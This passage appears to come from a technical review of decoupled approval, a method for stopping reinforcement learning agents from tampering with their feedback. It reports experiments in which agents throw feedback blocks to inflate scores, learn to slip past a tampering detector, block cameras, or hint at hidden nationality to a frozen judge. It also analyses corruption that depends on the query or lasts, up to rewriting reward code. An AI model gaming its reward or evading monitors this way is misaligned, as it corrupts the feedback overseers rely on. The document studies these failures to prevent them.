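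Convergence can also take a very long time. *Small steps no more* includes simulations with four actions, run ten times for a million steps at each of four learning rates. All the runs converged quickly at rates of 1 and 10. At the end, one of the ten runs at a rate of 100 was still far from the best action, as were three of the ten at a rate of 1,000. A large offset can cause similar delays for DA-PG because, like a high learning rate, it makes individual updates bigger.

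### Why Q-learning needs a correction

DA-QL keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, k) for each action k in each state s. After a query about k, it moves Q(s, k) part of the way towards the observed score d̃, to (1 − α)Q(s, k) + αd̃. The agent follows an ε-greedy policy, which picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise.

For Q-learning, drawing the two actions independently at each step isn't enough to cancel the corruption. Each table entry averages scores from many steps, and the policy changes between them. The same policy chooses both the action the agent takes and the action it asks about, so when the agent tampers a lot, it also asks about tampering a lot. Over the whole of training, queries about the corrupting action therefore tend to coincide with tampering.

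Suppose that an agent in the two-action problem spends 1,000 steps choosing the corrupting action 10% of the time, then 1,000 steps choosing it 90% of the time. The average offset is 1 in the first period and 9 in the second:

| Tampering rate | Queries about the good action | Their average score | Queries about the corrupting action | Their average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 900 | 2 | 100 | 1 |
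| 90% | 100 | 10 | 900 | 9 |
| Both periods | 1,000 | 2.8 | 1,000 | 8.2 |

The good action scores one point higher than the corrupting action in each period, but across both periods it averages 2.8 and the corrupting action averages 8.2. This reversal, an example of Simpson's paradox, occurs because most queries about the corrupting action came when every score was inflated, while most queries about the good action came when few scores were.

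The policy affects both what the agent asks about and what it does, so a query can correlate with corruption without influencing it. Uesato and colleagues call this confounding. When they ran DA-QL on the two-action problem without correcting for it, the algorithm's Q-table favored the corrupting action on almost every step.

In the plotted run, the agent alternates between tampering and taking the good action. While it tampers, an occasional query about the good action returns 11, so that action's value slowly rises. When it exceeds the corrupting action's value, the agent switches. The agent now mostly executes and queries the good action, so the scores lose their extra 10 points and the good action's value drops sharply. The corrupting action's value barely moves because the agent has almost stopped querying it. Soon the corrupting action has the higher value again, and the agent goes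 back to tampering.

A similar problem may affect other agents meant to be myopic. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had an agent play a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always earns more on the current step, and cooperating only helps the agent later, so an agent with γ = 0 should defect. Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate anyway, probably because policies change gradually. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so its value estimate for the current choice includes the benefits of the previous one. Rotating several learners through copies of the environment, so that they didn't face the results of their own earlier moves, removed the problem in this test.

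### A parallel with Newcomb's problem

Decoupling makes an action's score depend on the agent's policy as well as on the action, a situation decision theorists have long studied. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding a smaller sum. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expected the person to take that box alone. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version in which taking both boxes always yields 5 more reward than taking one, but the reward for either choice rises with the agent's probability of taking only one.

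The two-action problem has the same structure. A query about the good action always scores 1 more than a query about the other action, but all scores rise as the agent becomes more likely to tamper. The average score would be 10 for an agent that always tampered and 1 for an agent that never did.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this general type settles on a policy, the actions it chooses must be the best ones given that policy. They assume that the learner's value estimates become accurate for any policy it settles on and that it ends up choosing the highest-valued action. Always tampering doesn't meet this condition, because queries about the good action would then score 11 and queries about the corrupting action would score 10. In Newcomb's problem, this limitation keeps such a learner from taking one box, the policy with the higher payoff. In decoupled approval, the limitation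 is useful because the policy with the higher recorded feedback is the one that tampers.

But Bell and colleagues give examples where value-based agents can't converge to any policy, and their theorem on settled policies doesn't limit how long an agent that hasn't settled can spend on bad ones. In the plotted run, for example, uncorrected DA-QL keeps leaving the tampering policy and returning to it.

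### Weighting rare queries more heavily

The correction divides the learning rate by the probability of the query. In DA-QL, α = α_init / (M π_K(k | s)), where α_init is a small constant, M is the number of visits to the state so far, and π_K is the policy that chooses queries. This is a form of importance sampling, a standard way to correct an average when some cases occur more often than others.

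In the example with two periods, a query with a 10% chance gets a weight of 10, and one with a 90% chance gets a weight of about 1.11. Both periods then count equally for each action. The weighted averages are 5 for the corrupting action and 6 for the good one, which restores the true one-point difference. DA-PG doesn't need this weighting because the logarithm in its update already makes the same correction.

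Correcting for how often an agent chooses each action is an older idea than decoupled approval. In *Addressing Environment Non-Stationarity by Repeating Q-learning Updates* (2016), Abdallah and Kaisers describe a "policy bias" in ordinary Q-learning, where the value of an action changes faster the more often the agent chooses it. This bias is especially harmful in a noisy environment that changes over time. Tampering has much the same effect on a value table as such an environment, because the scores drift with the agent's behavior. Two earlier algorithms, Individual Q-learning and Frequency Adjusted Q-learning, dealt with policy bias by dividing the learning rate by the action's probability.

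Dividing the learning rate by a probability can make it grow without limit as the probability approaches zero. Frequency Adjusted Q-learning caps the adjustment, but Abdallah and Kaisers point out that the bias then returns for actions less likely than a set threshold, which are the ones that need the adjustment most. Their own solution is equivalent to repeating the update, for instance ten times for an action with a 10% chance of being chosen. DA-QL keeps enough exploration in the choice of queries that every action has at least an α_init chance of being the query, so the learning rate never exceeds 1. The executed action has no such minimum probability, so the agent can keep querying tampering actions while taking them less and less often.

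### What the theory guarantees for DA-QL

With the correction, every action's value has the same average learning rate in a given state, α_init/M. Call this β. Proposition 9 follows almost immediately: given the history so far, the expected change in Q(s, k) is

β (δ(s, k) − Q(s, k)) + β E[cₛ′].

The last term is the same for every query, so it can't change the ranking of the actions. If the supervisor prefers k₁ to k₂, either k₁ already ranks higher in the table or the average update raises k₁ relative to k₂.

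Suppose both values in the two-action problem are 5 and the agent tampers 90% of the time, so the average offset is 9. With the correction, the good action's value rises by 5β on average and the corrupting action's by 4β, where β is the learning rate. Without it, each change is multiplied by the probability of querying that action. The good action's value then rises by 0.5β and the corrupting action's by 3.6β, so the update favors the corrupting action.

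As training continues, Q(s, k) − Q(s, k′) converges with probability 1 to δ(s, k) − δ(s, k′) for any two actions k and k′ (Proposition 10). The Q-values may stay inflated, for example if the best action leads to a corrupted state. But the differences between them become correct, and those differences determine which action ranks highest.

The proof adapts a 1993 argument by Tommi Jaakkola and colleagues for ordinary Q-learning. It shows that each update shrinks the error in the difference between two values on average, while the offset adds only noise with an average of zero. The noise has bounded variance because every query keeps a minimum probability and there are finitely many states and actions. The learning rate also has to fall at the right speed. Rates of 1, 1/2, 1/3, … work because their sum is infinite, which lets the agent correct an error of any size, and the sum of their squares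 is finite, which makes the effect of the noise eventually fade.

Those sums run over visits to a state, so the result applies only to states that the agent keeps visiting. It also requires a table with a separate entry for each action in each state. A neural network shares parameters between entries, so changing one can shift the others.

### One hundred runs from random starting points

Uesato and colleagues tested this on the two-action problem by running each algorithm 100 times. They drew the starting values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, so some agents started out strongly favoring tampering. For each run, they measured how often the agent favored the good action.

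DA-QL favored the good action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs, and more than half the time in all of them. Without the correction, DA-QL passed 80% in only 15% of runs, and coupled Q-learning never did. DA-PG passed 80% in 95% of runs, while coupled policy gradients did so in none.

DA-PG's failures came from very unfavorable starting points, where the agent explored too little to learn. An agent that starts out tampering 99.9% of the time gets an average push, −p(1 − p), of about −0.001, which is 250 times weaker than when it tampers half the time. It also hardly ever requests feedback on the good action. These runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for staying random, but it wasn't always enough. The failures are consistent with Proposition 7 because the average update still pointed in the right direction.

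Uncorrected DA-QL's 15% success rate shows that decoupling alone can help if the agent has favorable starting values. In a separate test, Uesato and colleagues set the good action's starting value to 0 and the corrupting action's to −1. Uncorrected DA-QL then often learned the good action, while coupled Q-learning immediately learned to tamper. A decoupled agent sees an inflated score for tampering only if it tampers and asks about tampering on the same step. If each has a 10% chance, this happens on 1 step in 100. Uesato and colleagues expect this to help in many real tasks, especially if designers build checks into the training environment that make tampering unlikely at the start.

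## Does it stop tampering in simulated environments?

The two-action problem has no physical world, and its corruption fits the theory exactly. Uesato and colleagues ran their larger tests in REALab, DeepMind's simulator for studying tampering, where neural network agents can corrupt their feedback by moving objects. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in most episodes. The better of the two decoupled agents tampered no more often than an agent that had nothing to gain from it, although most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from approval and myopic optimization.

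### Feedback stored in movable blocks

In most simulators, the reward goes straight to the learning algorithm, and the agent can't intercept it from inside the simulated world. REALab puts the feedback inside that world. The agent controls an avatar with a first-person view and moves through rooms containing "registers", objects that store a number in a physical property. The program that plays the supervisor writes each score to a register, and the learning algorithm reads it from there. The agent's queries also reach the supervisor through a register.

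The registers in these experiments consist of two blocks, and the distance between them encodes the score. An agent that pushes, carries or throws a block changes the score. Moving the offset block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the base block corrupts every reading for the rest of the episode. For example, if a unit of distance is worth one point and the agent pushes the base block three units further from the offset block, every later score in that episode reads three points too high, whichever action the supervisor is judging.

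### The Unlock Door task

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent has a fixed time to collect apples. Small apples worth 1 point each lie around a large room. A large apple worth 10 points lies behind a locked door, which opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first and then take the large one. The best agent in the study averaged 14.8 points, equivalent to the large apple and about five small ones.

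The simulator records both the score that the supervisor's program wrote and the score that the agent read. Normally they match, apart from small errors in the simulated physics. Uesato and colleagues count an episode as one with tampering if the two differ by more than 10 at any point, which is a large gap when a whole episode is worth about 15 points. The measure doesn't reflect how long the scores differ or whether the agent gained anything from the corruption. A single hard knock to a block counts the same as holding it in place for a whole episode.

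### The agents and their simulated supervisor

The Q-learning agents are based on R2D2, a deep version of Q-learning in which the network has a memory and many copies of the agent gather experience at once. The policy-gradient agents use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Both use the same network design, except that the PPO agents have an extra layer to estimate a baseline. All agents that learn from approval use a discount factor of zero.

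The supervisor is also a neural network. Uesato and colleagues first trained an R2D2 agent on a secure version of the task, where it received the true rewards directly and moving a block could not change them. They used that agent's value estimates to judge other agents. An action's approval is its estimated value minus the average value of all available actions. If three actions have values of 9, 8 and 7, their approval scores are 1, 0 and −1. The secure version neither rewarded nor punished moving the blocks in itself, so this supervisor is tampering-agnostic.

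Each agent trained for 8 hours, except those using ordinary reinforcement learning, which trained for 24. The 8-hour runs used 80 parallel copies and took about 100 million steps. Uesato and colleagues then fixed each policy, measured it over 5,000 episodes, and averaged the results across two training runs with different random seeds.

| Agent | Feedback passes through registers | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
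|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Yes | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same with a tampering detector | Yes | 84% | 1.2 |
| Trained on secure rewards | No | 6% | 14.8 |
| The same with a tampering detector | No | 2% | 14.4 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | Yes | 26% | 9.5 |
| DA-QL without its learning-rate correction | Yes | 19% | 10.2 |
| DA-QL | Yes | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | Yes | 18% | 13.4 |
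| DA-PG | Yes | 6% | 13.7 |
| Offline imitation | No | 8% | 14.0 |
| DAgger imitation | No | 8% | 14.0 |

The return in the last column always comes from the true rewards, whatever feedback the agent learned from. The ordinary agent averaged one point per episode, so it had mostly given up on the apples and gone for the blocks instead.

### What myopia does and what decoupling adds

The agent trained on secure rewards had no reason to touch the blocks, but it tampered in 6% of episodes, which serves as a baseline. The ordinary reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78%. Approval with myopic optimization reduced the rate to 26% for the Q-learning agent and 18% for the policy-gradient agent. Adding decoupling reduced it further, to 12% for DA-QL and 6% for DA-PG, which matches the baseline.

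Decoupling therefore has a smaller effect than myopia relative to ordinary reinforcement learning. But it removed 70% of the excess tampering that remained after myopia in the Q-learning agent, and all of it in the policy-gradient agent.

The behavior of the coupled agents explains the split. Uesato and colleagues report that the coupled agent gathers apples as intended until its route brings it near a register. It then throws the register, which gives it a high observed score, and returns to the apples. It doesn't seek out registers, because a myopic agent gains nothing from walking towards a future opportunity. The DA-QL agent usually ignores the registers it comes near. How often a coupled agent tampers must therefore depend on the layout. If the registers were in a corner that the agent never visited while gathering apples, myopia alone might be enough to prevent tampering. If they were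 beside the sensor that unlocks the door, the coupled agent would probably do much worse than 18%.

This tendency to tamper in passing also explains why decoupling barely improved the policy-gradient agent's returns. The coupled version averaged 13.4 and the decoupled version 13.7, while returns for the same method varied by up to a point between seeds. The Q-learning agent's returns rose more, from 9.5 to 11.9.

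Two differences between the agents make it less certain how much of the improvement comes from myopia. The ordinary agent is an R2D2 agent, so the drop from 78% to 18% also reflects a change of learning algorithm; the drop to 26% is less affected by this. The approval agents also had better information, because their scores came from a network that could already solve the task, while the ordinary agent had to learn from delayed rewards which actions led to apples. This could account for some of the improvement.

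### Why an agent with no incentive still tampers

The blocks are solid objects in a room that the agent crosses many times. It can bump into one while turning towards an apple, and a hard enough bump changes the reading by more than 10. The agent trained on secure rewards shows how often this happens by accident, since its scores never passed through the blocks.

A tampering-agnostic supervisor does nothing to prevent such accidents. Walking around a block takes time the agent could use to collect apples, so the supervisor may slightly prefer the route that hits it. Most of the accidents were avoidable. When Uesato and colleagues added a penalty for tampering to the agent with secure rewards, its tampering rate fell from 6% to 2% and its return fell from 14.8 to 14.4.

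In his Alignment Newsletter review, Rohin Shah describes DA-PG's tampering as accidental in this sense, because its rate equals that of the agent with secure rewards. He suggests that the higher rate for DA-QL could be noise. Such noise could come from differences between training runs, but not from chance differences between episodes, which would shift a 12% rate by only about half a point over 5,000 episodes. Uesato and colleagues report that tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between seeds for every agent except the ordinary ones. That makes the 6-point gap look real, but two seeds are too few to estimate the variation well. Uesato and colleagues suggest that DA-QL's correction, which gives rare queries more weight, works less well with a neural network than with a table.

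### A detector that training defeated

A more obvious remedy is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled recordings of agents that did and did not tamper. They subtracted a penalty from the reward, proportional to the network's estimated probability of tampering. They also ended the episode whenever that probability passed 50%, so that an agent could not make up for the penalty by tampering more.

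The detector looked excellent beforehand. It caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that wasn't used to train the detector, and it never interrupted the agent with secure rewards.

An agent trained against the detector still ended up tampering in 84% of episodes, slightly more than the agent with no detector, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. It took longer to start tampering than the agent with no detector did. Uesato and colleagues point out that this delay could mislead designers. Someone watching early training would see tampering being caught and then disappearing, and could easily think the detector had worked when it stopped flagging anything.

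Uesato and colleagues explain that the penalty left the incentive to tamper in place. The agent could still get a very high score by corrupting its feedback, so it benefited from finding any gap in the detector, and it had 100 million steps or more in which to find one. A gap matters less for an agent with decoupled approval, which gains nothing on average from undetected tampering. They therefore recommend using the two together. They did not test that combination, but the drop from 6% to 2% in the agent with secure rewards suggests what a detector might add when the agent has no incentive to tamper.

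### Imitation through the same blocks

An agent can also learn without scores, by copying a demonstrator. In the offline version, the demonstrator controls the avatar during training and the agent learns to predict its actions. In DAgger, the agent chooses 90% of the actions itself and learns what the demonstrator would have done, which prepares it for situations that its own mistakes create. Both versions averaged 14.0 points and tampered in 8% of episodes.

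Those results are not comparable with the ones for decoupled approval, because both imitators received the demonstrations securely. When Uesato and colleagues sent the demonstrations through registers instead, DAgger's return fell by roughly half and the offline imitator's fell to about a quarter.

The paper attributes the imitation agent's errors more to how the demonstrations were encoded than to incentives. The register stored the demonstrator's action as a whole number, so if the demonstrator chose action 3 and an accidental bump had added 2 to every reading, the agent learned to copy action 5. The same bump would add 2 to every approval score without changing their order. This gives approval an advantage in REALab, but encoding the demonstrations differently might remove it.

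### Seek-Avoid

In the second REALab task, Seek-Avoid, the agent gathers objects with positive rewards and avoids objects with negative ones. Uesato and colleagues trained the supervisor differently for this task, using direct access to both the true and the observed reward to penalize tampering.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 68% | 1.6 |
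| Trained on secure rewards | 1% | 14.1 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 1% | 10.0 |
| DA-QL without its learning-rate correction | 1% | 11.6 |
| DA-QL | 3% | 13.4 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 1% | 14.4 |
| DA-PG | 1% | 13.7 |

Here decoupling made no difference to tampering. The coupled policy-gradient agent tampered at the same rate as DA-PG and had a slightly higher return. Uesato and colleagues attribute the equal rates to the supervisor's low scores for tampering, which either outweighed the gain from corruption or made it harder for the agents to find a rewarding way to tamper.

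Uesato and colleagues changed the supervisor because, with a tampering-agnostic one, the supervising network itself often tampered on this task, and so did agents trained on its approval. They give no figures for those runs, but the observation fits the theory that a decoupled agent learns what its supervisor approves of. If the supervisor approves of pushing through the blocks to collect objects, a perfectly trained decoupled agent will push through them too. In such a task, most of the tampering remains even without an incentive to tamper, so preventing it requires a supervisor that takes tampering into account.

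### A thousand random problems

REALab takes a lot of compute to run, so Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small problems at random, each with 10 states and 4 actions. They drew the rewards and transition probabilities from standard distributions and corrupted the feedback with a random offset for each state, scaled to exceed the rewards. The supervisor was a Q-learning agent trained on the uncorrupted version of each problem. They counted a run as a success if the agent's true return exceeded 80% of the supervisor's.

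DA-PG succeeded in all 1,000 problems, so its true failure rate on problems of this type is very probably below 0.3%. Coupled policy gradients succeeded in 35% of the problems. The coupled agents received higher observed approval but lower true approval, as the theory predicts.

These results support a narrower claim than the Unlock Door results, but with far more evidence. The corruption is query-independent by construction, so the results confirm that DA-PG learns well in practice when the theory's main assumption holds. They also show that coupled approval commonly fails, since it went wrong in about two-thirds of the problems even though nobody designed them to tempt an agent.

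### Weaknesses in the design

Two seeds are very few for deep reinforcement learning, where identical settings can give opposite outcomes. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained PPO agents on small grid puzzles with 20 seeds per configuration. In one configuration, where tampering was impossible, 11 of the 20 runs solved the puzzle. With only two seeds, there would be about a 30% chance that both succeeded and a 20% chance that both failed, so the results would be consistent but misleading about half the time. The approval agents in REALab seem to have varied less than that, but the ordinary agents' tampering rates varied by 20 points across three seeds. Uesato and colleagues attributed this variation to the scores that tampering produced, which were about 300 times larger than normal returns. The gap between 78% and 6% is too large to be explained by any plausible amount of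 noise. More runs would be most useful for confirming the gap between 18% and 6%, which is the evidence for decoupling itself.

The supervisor was close to ideal. It was an agent that had already solved the task using secure rewards, and it judged an action at every step without delay or fatigue. A person making one such judgement per second would need more than three years without a break to make 100 million. The experiment shows that a good policy can be taught through a corruptible channel, but not how well the method works when there is no solved version of the task to start from, which is when a designer would need it.

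The designers also made tampering possible for every agent. *REALab* explains that the platform is meant to model tampering problems that may arise when people deploy reinforcement learning. All of its feedback mechanisms consist of parts that the agent can influence. This is reasonable in a test of incentives, since we can't learn what an agent would do with a block if it never touches one. But we can infer little from the 78% about how often tampering would arise in a system that wasn't set up to study it. An agent that leaves the blocks alone could also still tamper with another kind of feedback mechanism.

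Finally, the agents in the 3D tasks use PPO, while Proposition 7 covers the plain policy gradient. PPO usually makes several updates from the same batch of experience. With the settings used in REALab, it stops raising an action's probability once that is 20% above its starting value, and stops lowering it once it is 20% below. PPO tries to raise the probability when the score is above the baseline and lower it when the score is below, and a large offset can reverse that direction. The offset can therefore affect which updates PPO cuts off, so the cancellation is exact only until PPO starts cutting updates off.

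DA-QL departs further from its proof. The proof requires a separate table entry and visit count for every state, but an agent in a 3D world rarely sees exactly the same image twice. Uesato and colleagues also acknowledge that corruption in REALab does not strictly satisfy their assumption of query-independence. They suspect that decoupling still works there because actions that break the assumption are rare enough during training. The Unlock Door results are evidence that the method can work even when its theoretical assumptions don't fully hold, at least in one task.

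### Tests since 2020

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared by December 2026. Access may be one obstacle, since Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described REALab as "our internal platform" when they shared drafts of the two papers. The random tabular problems need no special software, but nobody appears to have published a replication of those either.

Later papers mostly cite the argument for decoupled approval. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) calls decoupling a particularly pure form of process-based feedback, which judges an agent's individual steps instead of their results. It refers readers to the 2020 papers for the formal case. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) discusses decoupled approval as one of the earlier methods that its theory aims to unify.

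The closest later experiments are in *MONA*, which tests approval with myopic optimization but without decoupling. In its Camera Dropbox task, an agent on a small grid with two boxes is meant to push one into a hole, where a camera sees it and ends the episode. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole and score twice. Far-sighted agents learned to block the camera, but myopic agents did not. In the paper's language model experiments, both kinds of agent learned from identical feedback, which isolates the effect of myopia better than Unlock Door does.

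However, Camera Dropbox could not have shown a benefit from decoupling. Blocking the camera brings extra reward only several steps later, when the second box goes in, so a myopic agent has no reason to do it. In Unlock Door, throwing a block brings it at the next reading. Decoupling is meant for tampering with this kind of immediate reward, and *MONA* explicitly leaves one-step reward hacks to other methods.

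*MONA* also reports a failure in a scheme that it describes as conceptually related to decoupled approval. A language model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. To score the rewriting step, a separate, frozen model made a decision from the same text, and the score measured how good that decision was. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, and the frozen model picked up the hint. The score depended on what happened after the action, whereas decoupled approval uses a supervisor's opinion of an action that the agent need not have taken. The result is a reason not to replace that opinion with a measured outcome.

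Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, rechecked the neural-network version of that task using the results released with the original code. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of cases, while the myopic agent never did. Heath then replaced the ideal supervisor with classifiers trained on examples to predict good and bad behavior. The best agent trained with these classifiers never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the ideal supervisor. Heath attributes this to too little training. The pilots ran for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they don't show how much worse myopic approval works with an imperfect supervisor.

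Researchers have tested other defenses without comparing them to decoupled approval. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes an agent that examines surprising experiences before learning from them. It trains two temporary copies of itself, one with the new experience and one without, and discards the experience if its current value estimates favor the copy trained without it. Over 10 seeds in each of seven tasks, this agent performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The paper also compares it with the underlying learning algorithms, an agent that stopped learning early, and a method that keeps the policy close to a trusted one. One of the tasks contains a switch that changes the observed reward for collecting a rock from −1 to +10. This task would also suit a test of decoupled approval.

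Metoyer's main experiment shows why such tests need many runs and can't rely on an analysis of the reward alone. The agents had artificial needs, such as exploring and picking things up, and earned reward for relieving them. An extra action let them tamper by resetting all the needs at once. An agent could collect at most 0.75 points from its needs in an episode, and on each of 200 sampled layouts it could earn more by solving the puzzle. Even though tampering could not earn more than the task, PPO agents with the extra action solved the first puzzle in only 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. When 0.1 points were subtracted for each use of the action, agents solved the task in every run. The experiment shows that a tampering action can make a standard deep learning agent fail even when the reward favors the task. It doesn't test decoupling directly, because these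 agents were far-sighted and coupled.

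## What happens when corruption depends on the query or cannot be undone?

The proofs for decoupled approval assume that corruption adds the same amount to the score whichever action the agent asked about. Uesato and colleagues believe this assumption is too strong for many real-world settings. An edit to the satisfaction file might raise only some scores or wipe them all, and the file might never be repaired. The harm depends on the kind of corruption, how often the agent tampers, and whether the effects last.

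### The general bias

Write the observed score as δ(s, k) + b(s′, k), where b is the corruption, meaning the observed score minus the true one. Unlike the offset cₛ′, b can depend on the query. Let B(s, k) be the average corruption of a query about k, taken over the executed action and the state it leads to. The agent still draws the executed action independently of the query, so DA-PG's average update is α times

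Σₖ δ(s, k) ∇π(k | s) + Σₖ B(s, k) ∇π(k | s).

The first sum is the update from true approval, and the second is the bias. If B is the same for every query, the bias is zero for the same reason a fixed offset cancels.

Corruption only has to match across queries on average. A faulty logging program that adds a random amount to each score does no systematic harm if the average amount added is the same for every action queried.

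For a softmax policy, the average update raises an action's logit if the average observed score for queries about that action is above the policy's overall average, and lowers it if it is below. With two actions, the average update therefore shifts the policy toward the action with the higher average observed score.

### Corruption that lasts one step

In the two-action problem, true approval is 1 for the good action and 0 for the corrupting one, which the agent picks with probability p. Uesato and colleagues analyze only the case where tampering adds 10 to every score. The other rows below come from applying the bias formula to their example. A positive push makes tampering more likely.

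| Effect of tampering on the next score | Average score for the good action | Average score for the corrupting action | Decoupled push towards tampering | Coupled push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any score | 1 + 10p | 10p | −p(1 − p) | 9p(1 − p) |
| Adds 10 only if the query was about tampering | 1 | 10p | p(1 − p)(10p − 1) | 9p(1 − p) |
| Replaces any score with 10 | 1 + 9p | 10p | −p(1 − p)² | 9p(1 − p) |
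| Reverses the sign of any score | 1 − 2p | 0 | p(1 − p)(2p − 1) | −p(1 − p) |

The middle columns show averages for a decoupled agent. A coupled agent can't distinguish the first three kinds of corruption, because in each case it receives feedback of 1 after the good action and 10 after the corrupting one.

The second row describes what Uesato and colleagues call a self-aggrandizing action, one that can raise the observed score only for queries about itself. An edit to the satisfaction file would be self-aggrandizing if it searched for entries about editing the file and added 10 points to those alone. A decoupled agent receives the bonus only when it tampers and asks about tampering on the same step. If it tampers 5% of the time, the scores for tampering average 0.5, which is less than the good action's 1, so training discourages tampering. If it tampers 20% of the time, they average 2 and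 training encourages it. The threshold is the gap in true approval between the two actions divided by the bonus, which is 1/10, or 10%. A bonus of 100 would lower it to 1%. Coupled approval reinforces tampering however rarely the agent does it.

Tampering that replaces every score with the same number slows a decoupled agent's learning without reversing it. The agent learns nothing on steps when it tampers, but it still gets accurate scores on the others, so the average update keeps the right sign and shrinks by a factor of 1 − p, where p is the probability of tampering. An agent that tampers 99% of the time learns a hundred times more slowly. The same happens when a satisfaction file is capped at 10 and tampering adds 10 points, because every entry becomes a 10. A decoupled assistant would still learn to book, using the steps on which it left the file alone.

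Reversing the scores does more damage. If the agent tampers more than half the time, most of the scores it receives are reversed, and training makes it tamper even more. Coupled approval does better in this example, because the agent receives 0 after tampering and 1 after the good action. But this advantage depends on where zero lies on the supervisor's scale. If the true scores were −1 for the good action and −2 for tampering, a coupled agent would receive −1 after the good action and 2 after tampering, and would learn to tamper. The decoupled agent's threshold would still be 50%.

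### How rare self-aggrandizing actions must be

Uesato and colleagues suggest that guarantees may be possible under much weaker assumptions if the agent's chance of choosing a self-aggrandizing action is small enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

The 10% threshold supports their conjecture, but it applies to the average update, and a single update can push the agent past it. Suppose the agent starts out tampering 5% of the time and the learning rate is 0.1. On 1 step in 400, it tampers while asking about tampering, and reads a score of 10. That update raises its probability of tampering from 5% to 26%, where the average update favors tampering. The agent may learn to avoid tampering first, but the chance that this ever happens is still about 23%. With a learning rate of 0.01, the same update raises the probability only to 6%, and the agent would need about four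 of them close together to reach the threshold. A proof of the conjecture would therefore probably have to limit the size of the updates as well as the frequency of self-aggrandizing actions.

Having more actions to choose from helps at first. An agent that picks evenly among 100 actions takes each one 1% of the time, so a self-aggrandizing bonus of 10 adds only 0.1 to an action's average score.

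Rarity protects the agent only if the action that inflates the feedback is rare. Suppose ordinary good behavior triggers the inflation instead, because a bug in the logging program adds 10 points to the feedback on rewriting the file whenever the assistant books a ticket. In the two-action problem, feedback on tampering would then average 10(1 − p), and training would reinforce tampering until the agent did it 90% of the time.

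### Corruption that stays

Suppose the first act of tampering changes the scores permanently. If it adds 10 to every later score, the addition cancels exactly as a temporary one does. Even a coupled agent can recover if further tampering adds nothing more, because it then receives 11 for the good action and 10 for the corrupting one.

If tampering instead fixes every later score at 10, learning ends. The scores no longer carry any information about approval, so the average update is zero for every policy. Individual updates still change the policy, so it drifts at random unless the algorithm subtracts a baseline of 10.

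A permanent self-aggrandizing action is worse. After the first edit, every query about tampering returns 10 and every query about the good action returns 1, regardless of the action the agent just took. The average push towards tampering becomes 9p(1 − p), the same as in coupled approval. The 10% threshold no longer applies, and a single exploratory action is enough to remove decoupling's protection.

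The REALab experiments could not have revealed this problem. According to *REALab*, an agent can't use the two-block registers to raise feedback permanently for particular actions only.

### When one tampering action is too many

In his Alignment Newsletter review, Rohin Shah objects that the experiments reset the environment after every episode, which undoes any tampering. He argues that in many realistic cases nobody could reset the feedback, so the agent would never learn the right policy. He thinks decoupled approval is probably adequate when each act of tampering has a small effect and serious harm requires many such acts. It doesn't help when a single act is unacceptable, such as rewriting the source code of the reward function, because the damage occurs before any training update on that action.

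The two-action problem gives a rough estimate of how many such acts to expect. If an agent starts out tampering half the time, with additive corruption and a learning rate of 0.1, and every update equals its average, its probability of tampering falls to 0.1% after about 5,000 steps. By then it has tampered about 40 times. Because a softmax policy always gives every action some probability, the count keeps growing, though more and more slowly.

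DA-QL also eventually tries every available action in any state it keeps returning to. On the Mth visit to a state, it picks its executed action at random with probability 1/M, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the general point that learning algorithms with strong guarantees for broad classes of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter if they explore at random. A trap is a state that permanently limits how well an agent can do.

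An agent can also tamper by accident more easily when it takes high-level actions, because one such action can set off a long series of smaller ones. Uesato and colleagues expect real applications to use high-level actions, such as instructions to another controller, because people can judge these more easily than individual motor commands. An assistant choosing keystrokes is unlikely to rewrite its reward code by chance, but one choosing among commands such as "clean up the training directory" might do it on the first try.

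Shah partly answers his own objection. Current deep reinforcement learning systems learn mainly from experience, so removing the incentive to tamper affects an agent only after it has happened to tamper. A superintelligent system would also reason, so without an incentive to tamper it might work out in advance that tampering was pointless and never try it.

This reply matters most for tampering that would rarely happen by chance. *REALab* notes that designers may find large, lasting changes easier to prevent in advance than small ones, but such changes are also more attractive to any system that plans to maximize observed feedback. Replacing the rating system with one that always returns the top score takes planning, and an agent with no reason to do it probably won't do it by accident. However, the reply assumes that a system trained without an incentive to tamper will also reason as if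 it had none.

### Asking before acting

Another approach is to let the agent hand risky decisions to an advisor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act itself or delegate, in which case it watches the advisor act in its place.

Kosoy uses two environments to show why an agent needs help. In the first, action a gives the agent 1 point every time, while action b traps it forever in a state where it gets no points. In the second, the actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't guarantee that it will avoid the trap in both. Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming either that there are no traps or that the environment resets.

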